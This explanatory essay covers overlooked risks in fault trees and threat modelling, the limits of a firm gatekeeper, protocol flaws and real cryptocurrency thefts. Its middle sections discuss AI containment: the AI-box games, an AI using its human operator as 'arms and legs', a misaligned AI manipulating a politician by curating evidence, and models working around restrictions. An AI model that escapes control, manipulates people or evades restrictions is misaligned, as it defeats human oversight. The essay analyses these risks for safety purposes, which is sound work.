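The theory also assumes that naming the parts of a hypothesis, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, never reduces its support and usually increases it. For example, "engine, fuel or ignition trouble" tends to have more support than "mechanical trouble". A hypothesis therefore seems more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when its alternative is unpacked.

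Suppose a failure has four possible causes, and each has a support of 10 when someone names it. If people counted all the evidence for the other three, "something else" would have a support of 30, and each named cause would get a probability of 10/40, or 25 percent. But if people think of only half of that evidence when they consider "something else", its support is 15. Each cause then gets 10/25, or 40 percent, when people judge it on its own, and the four probabilities add up to 160 percent. Tversky and Koehler call such judgments *subadditive*, because the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole.

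The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much support the fault tree's missing branches lost. If we treat the full-tree estimates as support, the students gave the starting, ignition and mischief branches a combined 39 when those branches were on the page. When the branches were removed, the catch-all's share was 14 percent, which implies that the missing branches added only about 1 to the catch-all's support. For the mechanics, the figures are about 38 and 9.

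The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many apparent errors of this kind come from asking people for probabilities, when they are much better at counting cases. *Support Theory* provides some evidence for this, since subadditivity was weaker when people judged frequencies. But Strigini points out in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* that availability can also distort counting. The car experiment supports his point, because the students were estimating how many delays out of 100 each branch caused. A question about probabilities might have produced a larger bias.

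### When a longer list exaggerates the danger

Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches, although splitting it added no new way for a car to fail. An analyst could make almost any danger look larger by dividing it finely enough, and support theory does not imply that the longest list gives the best estimate.

Very small probabilities make this worse. A committee might list 100 independent attacks, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 of succeeding this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent. But if the members are reluctant to go below 1 percent for an attack they have just described in detail, and so write 1 percent for each, their figures imply a chance of about 63 percent.

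Discussing an unlikely danger can have a similar effect on the public. Slovic and colleagues recount how leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, drew attention to the remote risk that a newly created organism might escape. People praised them at first, but then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The scientists soon regretted raising the subject.

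A defender who knows about pruning bias should therefore give the catch-all more weight than feels natural, but the experiments do not show how much more. Statisticians can estimate what a search has not yet found, but they need records of the search, not just impressions of a list.

### Do trained analysts do better?

Most controlled studies of judgment test lay people, because experts are harder to recruit and cost more. The evidence on experts is scattered, but not reassuring. In one experiment, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. Slovic and colleagues report that the designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control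 systems, and that several early flights failed as a result.

Software engineers can also be wrong about how well they search. Strigini cites an experiment in which they consistently believed they found more bugs by testing a program than by reading its code, although the records showed that they found more by reading.

Security analysts have structured methods that are supposed to keep them from overlooking threats. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed. Its name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Analysts draw a diagram of the system and check it for threats of each kind.

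STRIDE has no catch-all category, but its categories are so broad that most attacks would fit one of them. The flaw in the cropped pictures, for example, clearly counts as information disclosure. An analyst checking a picture editor for information disclosure could use the category to classify that flaw, but would still have to think of the old data at the end of the file.

Researchers judge these methods by two measures. *Precision* is the share of the listed threats that are real, and *recall* is the share of the real threats that are on the list. If a system has 20 real threats and a team lists 10, of which 9 are real, its precision is 90 percent and its recall 45 percent. Anyone who knows the system can estimate precision by checking the list. Estimating recall requires comparing the team's list with a second one, and a threat missing from both is not counted. Measured recall is therefore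 likely to be too high.

A list of threats can be accurate and still leave out a lot. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an organisation that got very accurate results the first time it tried threat modelling, but that accuracy does not show what the participants failed to list. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares applying the STRIDE method to each component of a system with applying it to each interaction between components. An earlier experiment had found a significant difference between the variants in recall, the share of the real threats that analysts found, but not in precision or in the number of threats found per hour. A manager who read only the finished lists would have had no reason to prefer either variant. The replication again found no significant difference in precision or speed, but the teams that examined interactions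 did slightly better, contrary to the original result, so it is unclear which variant misses fewer threats.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares two teams in an example from the car industry. One used STRIDE, and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant that directs analysts towards a smaller number of important threats. The STRIDE team listed 27 threats. The researchers accepted 12 as correct and set aside the other 15 because the team had not described an attack or a weakness in enough detail. The eSTRIDE team listed 13 threats, all of them correct. The researchers judged none of either team's threats to be false, so both teams had perfect precision.

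The STRIDE team found four high-priority threats. The eSTRIDE team found the same four and four more. The STRIDE team's list, though longer, therefore missed at least half of the high-priority threats, and nothing on it would have revealed the omission. A third team might have found others that both missed. Because only one team used each method, the difference may be due more to the people than to the methods, but the STRIDE team missed four threats either way.

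Threat modelling is still useful despite such omissions, because a team that fixes four serious problems is better off than one that fixes none. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) mentions that practitioners in earlier studies agreed that threat modelling leads to more secure products. The review also cites an experiment in which people found more threats with *attack trees*, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller steps, than with another method, though the difference was not statistically significant.

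### Help from language models

A language model has read about far more attacks than any analyst can remember, so it might be good at adding the risks a list omits, but recent studies have mostly tested other skills. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models descriptions of threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories each threat belonged to. The best accuracy was 72 percent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 tended to leave out categories that applied, while Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often added categories that did not. A wrong label can lead a defender to skip a necessary precaution or take a useless one. All five models are now more than a year old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

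*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) gives a similar task to language models adapted to a particular field. It also counts unusable answers, including empty responses, invented categories and explanations that contradict the model's own label. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* describes an experiment on whether large language models help people decide if a proposed threat is real.

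In all three cases, someone has already written down the threat. Sorting and checking threats is useful, but a language model could do both perfectly without mentioning a threat that the analysts had missed. A more direct test would follow the car experiment. Researchers could remove known threats from a finished threat model, give the rest to analysts with and without a language model, and count how many of the missing threats each group restored.

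People have also tried to improve the categories. *AegisShield* (2025), which presents a threat-modelling tool based on generative AI, reviews several earlier adaptations of STRIDE. STRIDE-AI adapts the method to machine learning systems, while DIREST, a version for drone services, rearranges the letters of STRIDE to give priority to denial of service. New categories may well bring new threats to mind, but a new order mostly changes which threats analysts consider first.

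### A fault tree with a thief in it

The car experiment had no adversary who could exploit what people overlooked. Only the mischief branch involved anyone who wanted the car to fail, and students attributed 5 of every 100 delays to it, and mechanics 2.5. Other causes, such as a corroded battery terminal, do not become more common because a mechanic forgets them. The threat-modelling studies concern attacks, but they also compare lists with other lists, and nobody in them attacks the system after reading the analysts' work.

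This affects how to interpret the size of the catch-all. By the students' estimates, a garage that could prevent every fault named on the full tree would cut 100 delays to about 8, and it could reasonably ignore the rest. A homeowner who blocks every listed route into the house cannot count on the same improvement, because some burglars will switch to unlisted routes, and more of them may use those routes than before. An estimate of the danger from unlisted routes based on past burglaries would then be too low, even if the homeowner had no pruning bias.

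## Why is a firm gatekeeper mistaken for a complete defence?

Suppose a homeowner has turned away every stranger who came to the door, including people with parcels, petitions and stories about broken-down cars. The owner decides that no argument could ever change this, and concludes that the jewellery in the bedroom is safe. The owner may be right about the arguments, but a burglar could still climb through the bathroom window and take the jewellery without persuading anyone.

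A gatekeeper who says "No argument will move me" is making a claim about everything an adversary might say to one person, whereas "The jewellery is safe" is a claim about every route to the jewellery. A perfectly firm gatekeeper closes every route that depends on persuading the gatekeeper, but safety requires closing all routes. Firmness therefore guarantees safety only if every route depends on persuading the gatekeeper.

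That condition is even stricter than *complete mediation*, the property that every route to the protected thing passes through the gatekeeper, because an adversary can also get past a gatekeeper by deception. For example, a homeowner who is firmly committed to keeping burglars out may still open the door to one with a forged police badge.

People probably make this mistake because they are more aware of their own resolve than of whether a window is latched. They also give too little weight to causes of failure that nobody has named, as the car experiment showed, and persuasion is the only cause named in the question "Could anyone talk you into it?"

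### One gatekeeper and twenty other routes

Suppose a gatekeeper gives in to an adversary 0.1 percent of the time. The adversary also has twenty other routes, and each has a 3 percent chance of being open, independently of the rest. The adversary fails only if the gatekeeper holds firm and all twenty routes are closed. The chance of that is

0.999 × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.543.

The total risk is therefore 45.7 percent. A gatekeeper who never gives in would lower it only to 45.6 percent. Keeping the original gatekeeper and closing one of the twenty other routes would lower it to 44.0 percent, an improvement about thirty times as large.

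The same calculation gives these total risks for other gatekeepers and other routes:

| How often the gatekeeper gives in | No other routes | Twenty routes, each with a 1% chance of being open | Twenty routes, each with a 3% chance of being open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 59.1% | 72.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 26.4% | 51.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 19.0% | 46.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| Never | 0% | 18.2% | 45.6% |

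If there are no other routes, the risk depends entirely on the gatekeeper. With twenty other routes at 3 percent each, replacing a gatekeeper who gives in 50 percent of the time with one who gives in 1 percent of the time is still well worth doing, since it cuts the risk from 72.8 to 46.2 percent. After that, making the gatekeeper firmer barely lowers the risk until somebody deals with the other routes.

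These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a single mistake opened all twenty routes 3 percent of the time, the total risk would be only 3.1 percent, but a perfect gatekeeper would still lower it only to 3.0 percent. The calculation also assumes that the adversary finds any open route, which is truer of a patient burglar than of a hasty one.

It would be hard to establish that a person gives in only 0.1 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, N trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/N, so it would take about 3,000 conversations without a lapse. At two hours each, that is 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. Even a gatekeeper with only a 0.1 percent chance of giving in each day has a 22 percent chance of doing so at least once in 250 working days.

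### The AI-box games

Much of the argument about gatekeepers goes back to a game that Yudkowsky invented in 2002. People kept suggesting that the makers of a very powerful AI could run it on sealed hardware and let it only exchange text with them until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would persuade them to let it out. When they answered that they could always say no, he offered to play the AI in a private chat, with the doubter as gatekeeper.

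Yudkowsky played twice that year, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box, and each had to talk to him for at least two hours. Both let him out. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret so that nobody could read one and decide they would have resisted that particular argument.

After the second game he wrote down rules for future ones. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including being illogical or simply refusing. The person playing the AI may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it.

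The last rule excludes tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out". It also excludes cases where the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a nanotechnology factory or gives the AI a limited internet connection, although Yudkowsky remarks that a real AI could obviously use either to get loose. He also mentions that a real AI might persuade a night janitor with a mobile phone, but in the game only the gatekeeper can release it. In effect, the rules remove every route in R that is not also in A.

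Yudkowsky had a good reason to exclude other routes. He wanted to test the strong claim that no AI could persuade a person who had firmly decided against releasing it, and other routes would have confused the result. But excluding them means that a gatekeeper can win the game while the AI in the story is already loose. He suggested a variant in which the AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan horse, with a third person reading the chat to judge whether this had happened. He said he did not have time to play it himself.

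When people proposed sealing an AI in a box, Yudkowsky usually answered that a superintelligence would simply persuade them to release it, if it did not do something more creative (*Shut up and do the impossible!*, 2008). His answer allowed for other routes, but the AI-box game tested only persuasion, and most of the later argument has been about persuasion too.

### Wins and losses

After Yudkowsky won the first two games, people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He played three more games for high stakes, winning the first and losing the other two, which left him with three wins out of five. He then stopped, partly because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

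In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as gatekeeper, by keeping an opponent called Fjoelsvider in the box, and once as the AI, by getting SoundLogic to let it out. SoundLogic had wanted to play because they could not imagine what sort of argument might work, and decided afterwards that releasing the AI had been a mistake. Tuxedage also lost at least three other games that year.

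A more recent gatekeeper was just as confident. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes at first dismissing a challenge from a housemate, Ra, believing it was impossible to lose. The two typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours, though the rules require only two, and Datawitch let Ra out.

Several people who could not imagine any argument that would persuade them lost to an ordinary human being within an evening. Yudkowsky describes their failure to think of one as a mental search that has not yet found it. This is the same weakness as in a list of attacks, because the gatekeeper has rejected every argument they considered and concluded that the rest would fail too.

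It is much less clear how often gatekeepers lose. One commenter on Datawitch's post had "predictably" won as gatekeeper and never reported it, and suspected others had done the same. The secrecy rule also makes it hard to tell why a gatekeeper gave in. Some may not have cared about a fictional disaster, or may have wanted people to take the danger from AI more seriously. At least one outsider read the log of Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but that does not reveal a gatekeeper's motives.

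The stakes may matter as well. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper stood to gain $20 or less and one of the three with thousands of dollars at stake. But five games are too few to settle this, and Yudkowsky thought the people who offered him large sums were also different, in that they were mostly curious and not really convinced that nothing could persuade them. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

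One of Datawitch's readers offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000, or up to ten times those stakes, that no human player could get out, and expected nobody to accept. Anyone with better than a 1 in 11 chance of winning should have taken the bet. If nobody did, that would suggest that potential opponents did not think their chances were good, but it would not come close to showing that the gatekeeper gives in only 0.1 percent of the time.

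### Refusing everything

A gatekeeper can win simply by ignoring what the AI writes. Tuxedage points out that Yudkowsky's rules allow the gatekeeper to answer every message with "k". A reader on the Something Awful forums, whom Yudkowsky quotes, proposed typing "No" every few minutes for two hours while looking at other web pages. Tuxedage thought such tactics went against the spirit of the game and banned them in a revised set of rules, but agreed that gatekeepers should normally win. The advice to gatekeepers includes deciding in advance not to release the AI whatever happens, giving half-hearted replies to difficult questions, and repeating "I must not lose" throughout.

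A gatekeeper who can keep refusing for two hours would probably win the game nearly every time. A sheet of paper with "No" written on it would win too, so winning doesn't show that a gatekeeper could secure a prison. In another comment on Datawitch's post, someone argued that prisoners and guards play a version of the game a million times a day, and that prisoners almost always lose. A person who worked in a hospital system replied with two alerts about prisoners who had escaped from their escorts while receiving medical treatment, apparently without persuading a guard of anything.

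AI systems can also get past restrictions without making an argument. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported cases in which its models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A commenter on Tuxedage's post argued that people who read the log of a game may notice that its arguments would not have worked on them, but forget that the AI's player would have chosen different arguments for them. They then believe they could defeat the player because they could resist the arguments in one game. The same reasoning applies to attacks outside the conversation, since a gatekeeper who has defeated every argument has still defeated only one kind of tactic.

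### Alice

Even a gatekeeper who never releases the AI has to use it for something, or there would have been no reason to build it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that an AI's owners could make it harmless by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but then it could not cure cancer or invent anything.

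Suppose an AI may talk to one person, Alice, and its owners hope to get new technology through her. If the technology is beyond what humans could invent, Alice will have to carry out many steps she does not fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "the AI essentially has been given arms and legs" in the form of Alice.

Suppose Alice, the gatekeeper, refuses every time the AI asks her to release it, but then builds a machine from a design it gives her. If the machine does something she did not expect, her refusals have not helped. She would still have won the AI-box game, because under its rules accepting a dangerous design does not count as releasing the AI.

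People often take the argument to be that a clever enough AI could manipulate even the most suspicious gatekeeper. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could, but their more general point is that any channel through which an AI can do useful things is also a channel through which it can do harmful ones. A gatekeeper completely immune to persuasion would refute the claim about manipulation but not the argument about Alice.

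The argument depends on Alice being unable to check what she is told to do. If she asks for the prime factors of a 300-digit number, she can check the answer by multiplying them together, without trusting the AI. A new drug is much harder to check. Trials take years, and researchers may miss a harmful effect they did not think to look for. Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they say that you lose the safety as soon as you use the AI, because some useful answers are easy to verify. Their claim is more plausible for inventions that no human understands, which are the ones they have in mind.

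They also find the debate rather quaint, because AI companies now routinely connect their models to the internet and to people's email. The gatekeeper's firmness then matters even less, since the AI takes many actions that no gatekeeper reviews.

### When is a gatekeeper enough?

Some gatekeepers are close to a complete defence. On a well-designed computer, a program can open a file only through the operating system, because the hardware blocks every other way of reading the disk. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, the computer security consultant James P. Anderson described the general form of such a gatekeeper, which he called a *reference monitor*, and gave three conditions for relying on it.

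The system must consult the reference monitor every time a program asks for access, a condition called complete mediation. The homeowner's front door fails this condition because an intruder can use the window instead. It must also be impossible to tamper with the monitor or its decisions. Finally, the monitor must be simple enough to examine and test thoroughly, since a gatekeeper with hidden mistakes may approve requests it should refuse.

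Anderson and Needham describe how hackers tampered with decoders to get around a satellite television broadcaster's firm decision to cut off customers who stopped paying. The broadcaster sent a message over the air that told the customer's decoder to disable the smart card, but hackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the message. The customer kept watching, even though nobody had persuaded the broadcaster to change its decision.

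A human gatekeeper has trouble meeting the requirement of simplicity, because nobody can examine a person's mind as thoroughly as a short program. The AI-box games are a crude attempt to test the gatekeeper's mind from outside. They do not test complete mediation or resistance to tampering, because the rules guarantee both.

A useful gatekeeper also needs true information. Someone who refuses every request needs to know nothing about them, but a bank clerk, a prison governor or Alice has to approve some, and can only choose correctly by knowing what each one would do. If an adversary controls the description of a request, the gatekeeper can apply the right rule perfectly and still approve the wrong request.

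*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes an imaginary AI that wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI has been right about many surprising things, so the politician has good reason to listen to it. Over a month, reports, messages from voters and remarks by staff all count against the adviser, and much of this material comes from the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find.

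The politician might think independently, resist all pressure and still reach the wrong conclusion. The essay argues that the more serious problem is that people might not notice anything was wrong, though they picture persuasion as something like a salesman's pitch. The scenario assumes that few people supervise the AI and that it can shape most of what the politician reads. Even a weak-willed politician would be harder to mislead if they had sources the AI could not influence.

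### The confused deputy

An adversary can also trick a gatekeeper into using its own authority on the adversary's behalf. Norm Hardy described the standard example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let customers use a compiler to translate their programs. The compiler saved usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

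Customers could ask the compiler to write debugging information to a file they named. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request. The debugging information then replaced the billing records.

The operating system checked the request, as complete mediation requires, and applied its rule correctly. The compiler also worked as designed. But it had two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's, and did not keep track of which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*. It misuses its authority without being persuaded to, so making it harder to persuade would not help.

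Anderson and Needham discuss a similar problem with trusted servers. In the Wide Mouthed Frog protocol, Alice wants to share a temporary key with Bob. She sends the key and the current time to a server. The server replaces her time with its own and forwards the key to Bob, who accepts it only if the time is recent.

An adversary can copy the server's message and send it back as if Bob were asking to share the key with Alice. The server attaches a new time and forwards it. By repeating this in both directions, the adversary can keep an old key in use indefinitely, and perhaps steal one of the users' smart cards in the meantime. The server follows the protocol throughout and never reveals a secret. Anderson and Needham warn designers not to let an opponent use them as an *oracle*, something that performs an operation for anyone who asks in the right form.

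### Thefts without persuasion

One bank wrote encrypted PINs on its customers' cards, and its cash machines reliably refused to pay anyone whose PIN did not match the card. But the machines checked only whether the person knew the card's PIN, not whether they owned the account. A thief could change the account number on his card and still pass the check with his own PIN.

No bank employee had to believe a false story for this attack to work, and a stricter cash machine would still have paid out. Standards shared between banks already required the encryption to include the account number, but this bank's system was older than them. After at least two criminal trials and some bad publicity, the bank began checking every transaction with its central computer.

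Anderson and Needham describe a comparable mistake with prepayment electricity meters, which customers topped up at home with tokens bought at a shop. The designers of one system protected the value recorded on the token but not the code for the price of electricity. The meter correctly confirmed how much money was on a token, but people could still produce tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever.

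Ross Anderson's survey of failures in banking systems and another survey of utility meters suggest that these two cases are not unusual. Anderson and Needham summarise both surveys as showing that, in the great majority of actual failures, people had exploited blunders in design and management. Attackers rarely broke the encryption itself, even where a wealthy opponent could have done so.

The surveys date from the mid-1990s and cover only two industries. Management blunders might also include cases where an employee was too easily persuaded, so we can't conclude from the summary that persuasion was rare. But the summary does show that encryption, the most carefully built barrier, was seldom what failed. A bank that responded to these frauds by buying a stronger cipher would have made the same mistake as the owner who resolves to be even firmer at the front door.

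### Thefts in which somebody else gave way

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a *cold wallet*, which its owner keeps disconnected from the internet. Moving the money required approval from at least three people. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of agreeing to a theft, the chance that three would agree would be one in a billion.

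The thieves altered the web page on which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions, rather than trying to convince the signers (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the signers were approving a request that handed control of the cold wallet to the thieves. The page behaved normally for everyone else, and for Bybit until the company was about to move money from that wallet.

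Three signers would have been a good defence against bribery or persuasion, but they were a poor one against a false screen because they all relied on the same software. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event defeats several layers of defence together. The signers would have won under the rules of the AI-box game, where tricks do not count.

Each approval also went through a small hardware device that could display details of the transaction. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator's view that the signers approved the false transaction blindly, without checking the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers did not check carefully, but point out that the data was hard for people to read and that the false transaction looked much like a real one. Telling the signers to be more careful would therefore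 have been of limited help.

Bybit also had an automatic system for spotting suspicious withdrawals. A security researcher told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction may seem normal if an attacker has gained access through deception. The system was another gatekeeper, but it did not monitor the computer where the attack began.

That computer belonged to a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that the developer had added files from a contaminated project, and that there were signs of *social engineering* (manipulating people to gain access). So the thieves probably did deceive somebody. But this person did not work for Bybit, could not approve its transfers, and was unlikely to appear on a list of the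 people guarding its money.

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) gives the exchange's account. In June 2026 an employee who worked on its wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

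In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed for a position that did not exist and met by video with the head of an invented company. The engineer then downloaded malicious code. On October 20 the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft.

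The hackers had to convince the engineer that a job offer was real, but they never had to persuade anyone to send them $6.3 billion. If Binance had asked all its wallet developers beforehand whether any argument could make them hand over the money, they could truthfully have said no, and so could the engineer who received the fake job offer.

The theft from Binance may have succeeded without breaking its strongest protection. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that anyone had obtained the private keys, the secret numbers that authorise transfers from a wallet. Binance's first impression was that an attacker had used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals through it. If so, the service was a confused deputy, with the authority to move money but no way to detect that the instructions came from a thief.

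Binance told reporters that it had also detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats that year. The FBI attributed this theft to a North Korean group too, but North Korea denied it. The exchange began suspending withdrawals once it noticed the large transfers, but The Straits Times reports that this alone could not stop all the unauthorised transfers. The last one went through nearly four hours after the first.

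## What can be proved about attacks nobody has thought of?

Defenders can sometimes prove something about attacks nobody has thought of. They state a limit on what the adversary can do, then prove a result that holds for every method within that limit. Similarly, the rules of chess make it impossible for a king and a bishop to checkmate a lone king, and we can know this without listing every possible game.

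Electronic car keys are a simple example. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that the first key fobs sent a secret code by radio, and the car unlocked if the code matched its own copy. A thief could record the signal and play it back later. In a better design, the car picks a long random number, or *nonce*, and encrypts it with a key it shares with the fob. It unlocks only if the fob sends back the right nonce. A recording is useless because the car picks a different nonce next time. A 40-byte nonce has 2³²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁶, so guessing will not work either.

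To prove anything about this design, we have to decide what the thief can do. Researchers usually choose the *Dolev–Yao* model, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. Its intruder controls the whole network and can copy, redirect, delete and create messages. The intruder is also a legitimate user of the system and can do almost unlimited work, but cannot guess a nonce or open an encrypted message without the key.

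Suppose we want to prove that the intruder never learns the key inside the fob. The intruder does not have the key at the start, and the car and the fob use it but never send it, even in encrypted form. The intruder can take apart any message they can open and build new messages from the pieces, but none of these steps can produce a key that was never in a message. An intruder who lacks the key before a step therefore still lacks it afterwards, so the proof covers infinitely many attacks, of any length, without describing any of them.

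Such a proof cannot show that the car will ever unlock, because the intruder can delete messages. The design also ensures only that the fob answered, not that it was near the car. If the fob answers automatically, two thieves with radios can relay the messages between a car in the street and a fob on the owner's hall table, and unlock the car without learning the key.

### Needham and Schroeder's protocol

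Anderson and Needham credit the mathematician John Conway with a similar trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess. You play two grandmasters at once, as white against one and black against the other, and relay their moves between them. Gavin Lowe's attack on Needham and Schroeder's 1978 protocol works in much the same way.

The protocol uses *public-key encryption*. Each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which they need to open it. Alice and Bob want to confirm that they are talking to each other, and exchange three messages:

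1. Alice picks a nonce and sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob picks a nonce of his own and sends both nonces to Alice, encrypted with her public key. Only Bob could have read Alice's nonce, so Alice concludes that Bob is there.
3. Alice sends Bob's nonce back to him, encrypted with his public key. Only Alice could have read it, so Bob concludes that Alice is there.

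Alice and Bob can now use the two nonces, which nobody else should know, to calculate a key for the rest of their conversation.

Lowe's attack begins when Alice starts the protocol with Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest user. Charlie then contacts Bob and pretends to be Alice:

| Step | From | To | Contents | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Charlie | Alice's nonce and her name | Charlie |
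| 2 | Charlie | Bob | Alice's nonce and her name | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Charlie | Alice's nonce and Bob's nonce | Alice |
| 4 | Charlie | Alice | Alice's nonce and Bob's nonce | Alice |
| 5 | Alice | Charlie | Bob's nonce | Charlie |
| 6 | Charlie | Bob | Bob's nonce | Bob |

Charlie cannot open Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who opens it for him. Alice sees nothing wrong, because she sent Charlie a nonce and it came back with another, which she assumes is Charlie's. She returns the second nonce to Charlie in a message he can open. By the end Bob believes he is talking to Alice, and if Bob is a bank, Charlie can ask him to transfer Alice's money.

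According to Paulson, Lowe found the attack through *model checking*, in which a program explores the states that a simplified version of a system can reach. Lowe repaired the flaw by having Bob include his own name with the two nonces in his reply. Alice expects to see Charlie's name, so she would stop when she saw Bob's. Charlie cannot change the name because he cannot open the message.

Anderson and Needham advise designers to put a person's name in any message whose meaning depends on who that person is. They also show how easy it is to leave a name out. In a protocol by Woo and Lam, Alice proves her presence to Bob's machine with the help of a trusted server. Charlie could impersonate her by logging on at about the same time and swapping the server's replies. One of the two authors had proposed adding Alice's name to the server's reply. But if Alice logged on to Charlie's machine, Charlie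 could still start a login to Bob's machine in her name and have her answer Bob's challenge, because the messages didn't include Bob's name.

### Needham's defence

Paulson, who knew Needham, recalls that Lowe's attack annoyed Needham. Needham and Schroeder had assumed an intruder who could put a computer on every line and alter, copy, replay or forge messages. But they had designed the protocol for people who "choose to communicate securely", and had not assumed that the intruder might be one of them. Lowe's attack can begin only if Alice starts the protocol with a dishonest user. Dolev and Yao's model, published five years after the protocol, does let the intruder be a user. The protocol therefore fails in that model but does what Needham and Schroeder intended under their own assumptions.

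Paulson concludes, "Verification is meaningless unless you are explicit about what you are trying to prove." Needham had been explicit, but Paulson adds that almost nobody seems to have noticed. Needham was right that Lowe had assumed a stronger intruder, but an organisation with thousands of users can hardly assume that all of them are honest. It needed to know about Lowe's attack whatever the original paper had assumed.

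Researchers can also go wrong by studying a system that differs from the real one. Paulson complains that security researchers get credit for new attacks, which encourages some of them to publish impossible ones, such as attacks in which the intruder puts two nonces in a space that has room for only one. People who write proofs have the opposite incentive, and Paulson gives an embarrassing example from his own work. He verified a protocol that let any number of users authenticate one another. Its designers had hidden the keys with an operation called exclusive-or, instead of encryption, to avoid American export controls. Paulson had no way to reason about exclusive-or, so he proved the protocol secure with encryption in its place.

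The version with exclusive-or turned out to let any user who cheated obtain all the keys. Exclusive-or combines a key with a random-looking number bit by bit, and combining the result with the same number again cancels the number out. If someone hides two keys with the same number, an adversary who knows one of the keys can combine the two results to cancel the number and then calculate the other key. Paulson's proof remained correct for the protocol with encryption.

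In 1997 Paulson told Robert Morris about his work. Morris had helped to introduce hashed passwords at Bell Laboratories, and was by then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency (NSA). He replied, "Never forget the three B's: Burglary, Bribery and Blackmail." Paulson remarks that none of these matters in the world of cryptographic protocols. That is true of the proofs, because the Dolev–Yao intruder cannot break into Alice's office. But Morris's advice matters to anyone who relies on the proofs. A burglar who steals Alice's private key can pose as her even in Lowe's repaired protocol, because the theft happens outside the protocol.

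### Guessing a hidden bit

The Dolev–Yao model assumes perfect encryption. To assess a real encryption scheme, cryptographers often use a game in which the adversary has limited computing time. A referee chooses a secret key and tosses a coin. The adversary may ask the referee to encrypt any messages it likes, and then submits two messages of equal length. The referee encrypts the first if the coin landed heads and the second if tails. The adversary sees the result and guesses how the coin landed.

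A blind guess is right half the time. The scheme is secure for a running time t and a small number ε if

P(the adversary guesses correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε

for every adversary that runs in time t. For example, t might be 2⁸⁰ steps and ε might be 2⁻⁴⁰. A computer that performs a trillion steps a second would need about 38,000 years for 2⁸⁰ steps, and would then have improved on a blind guess by less than one in a trillion.

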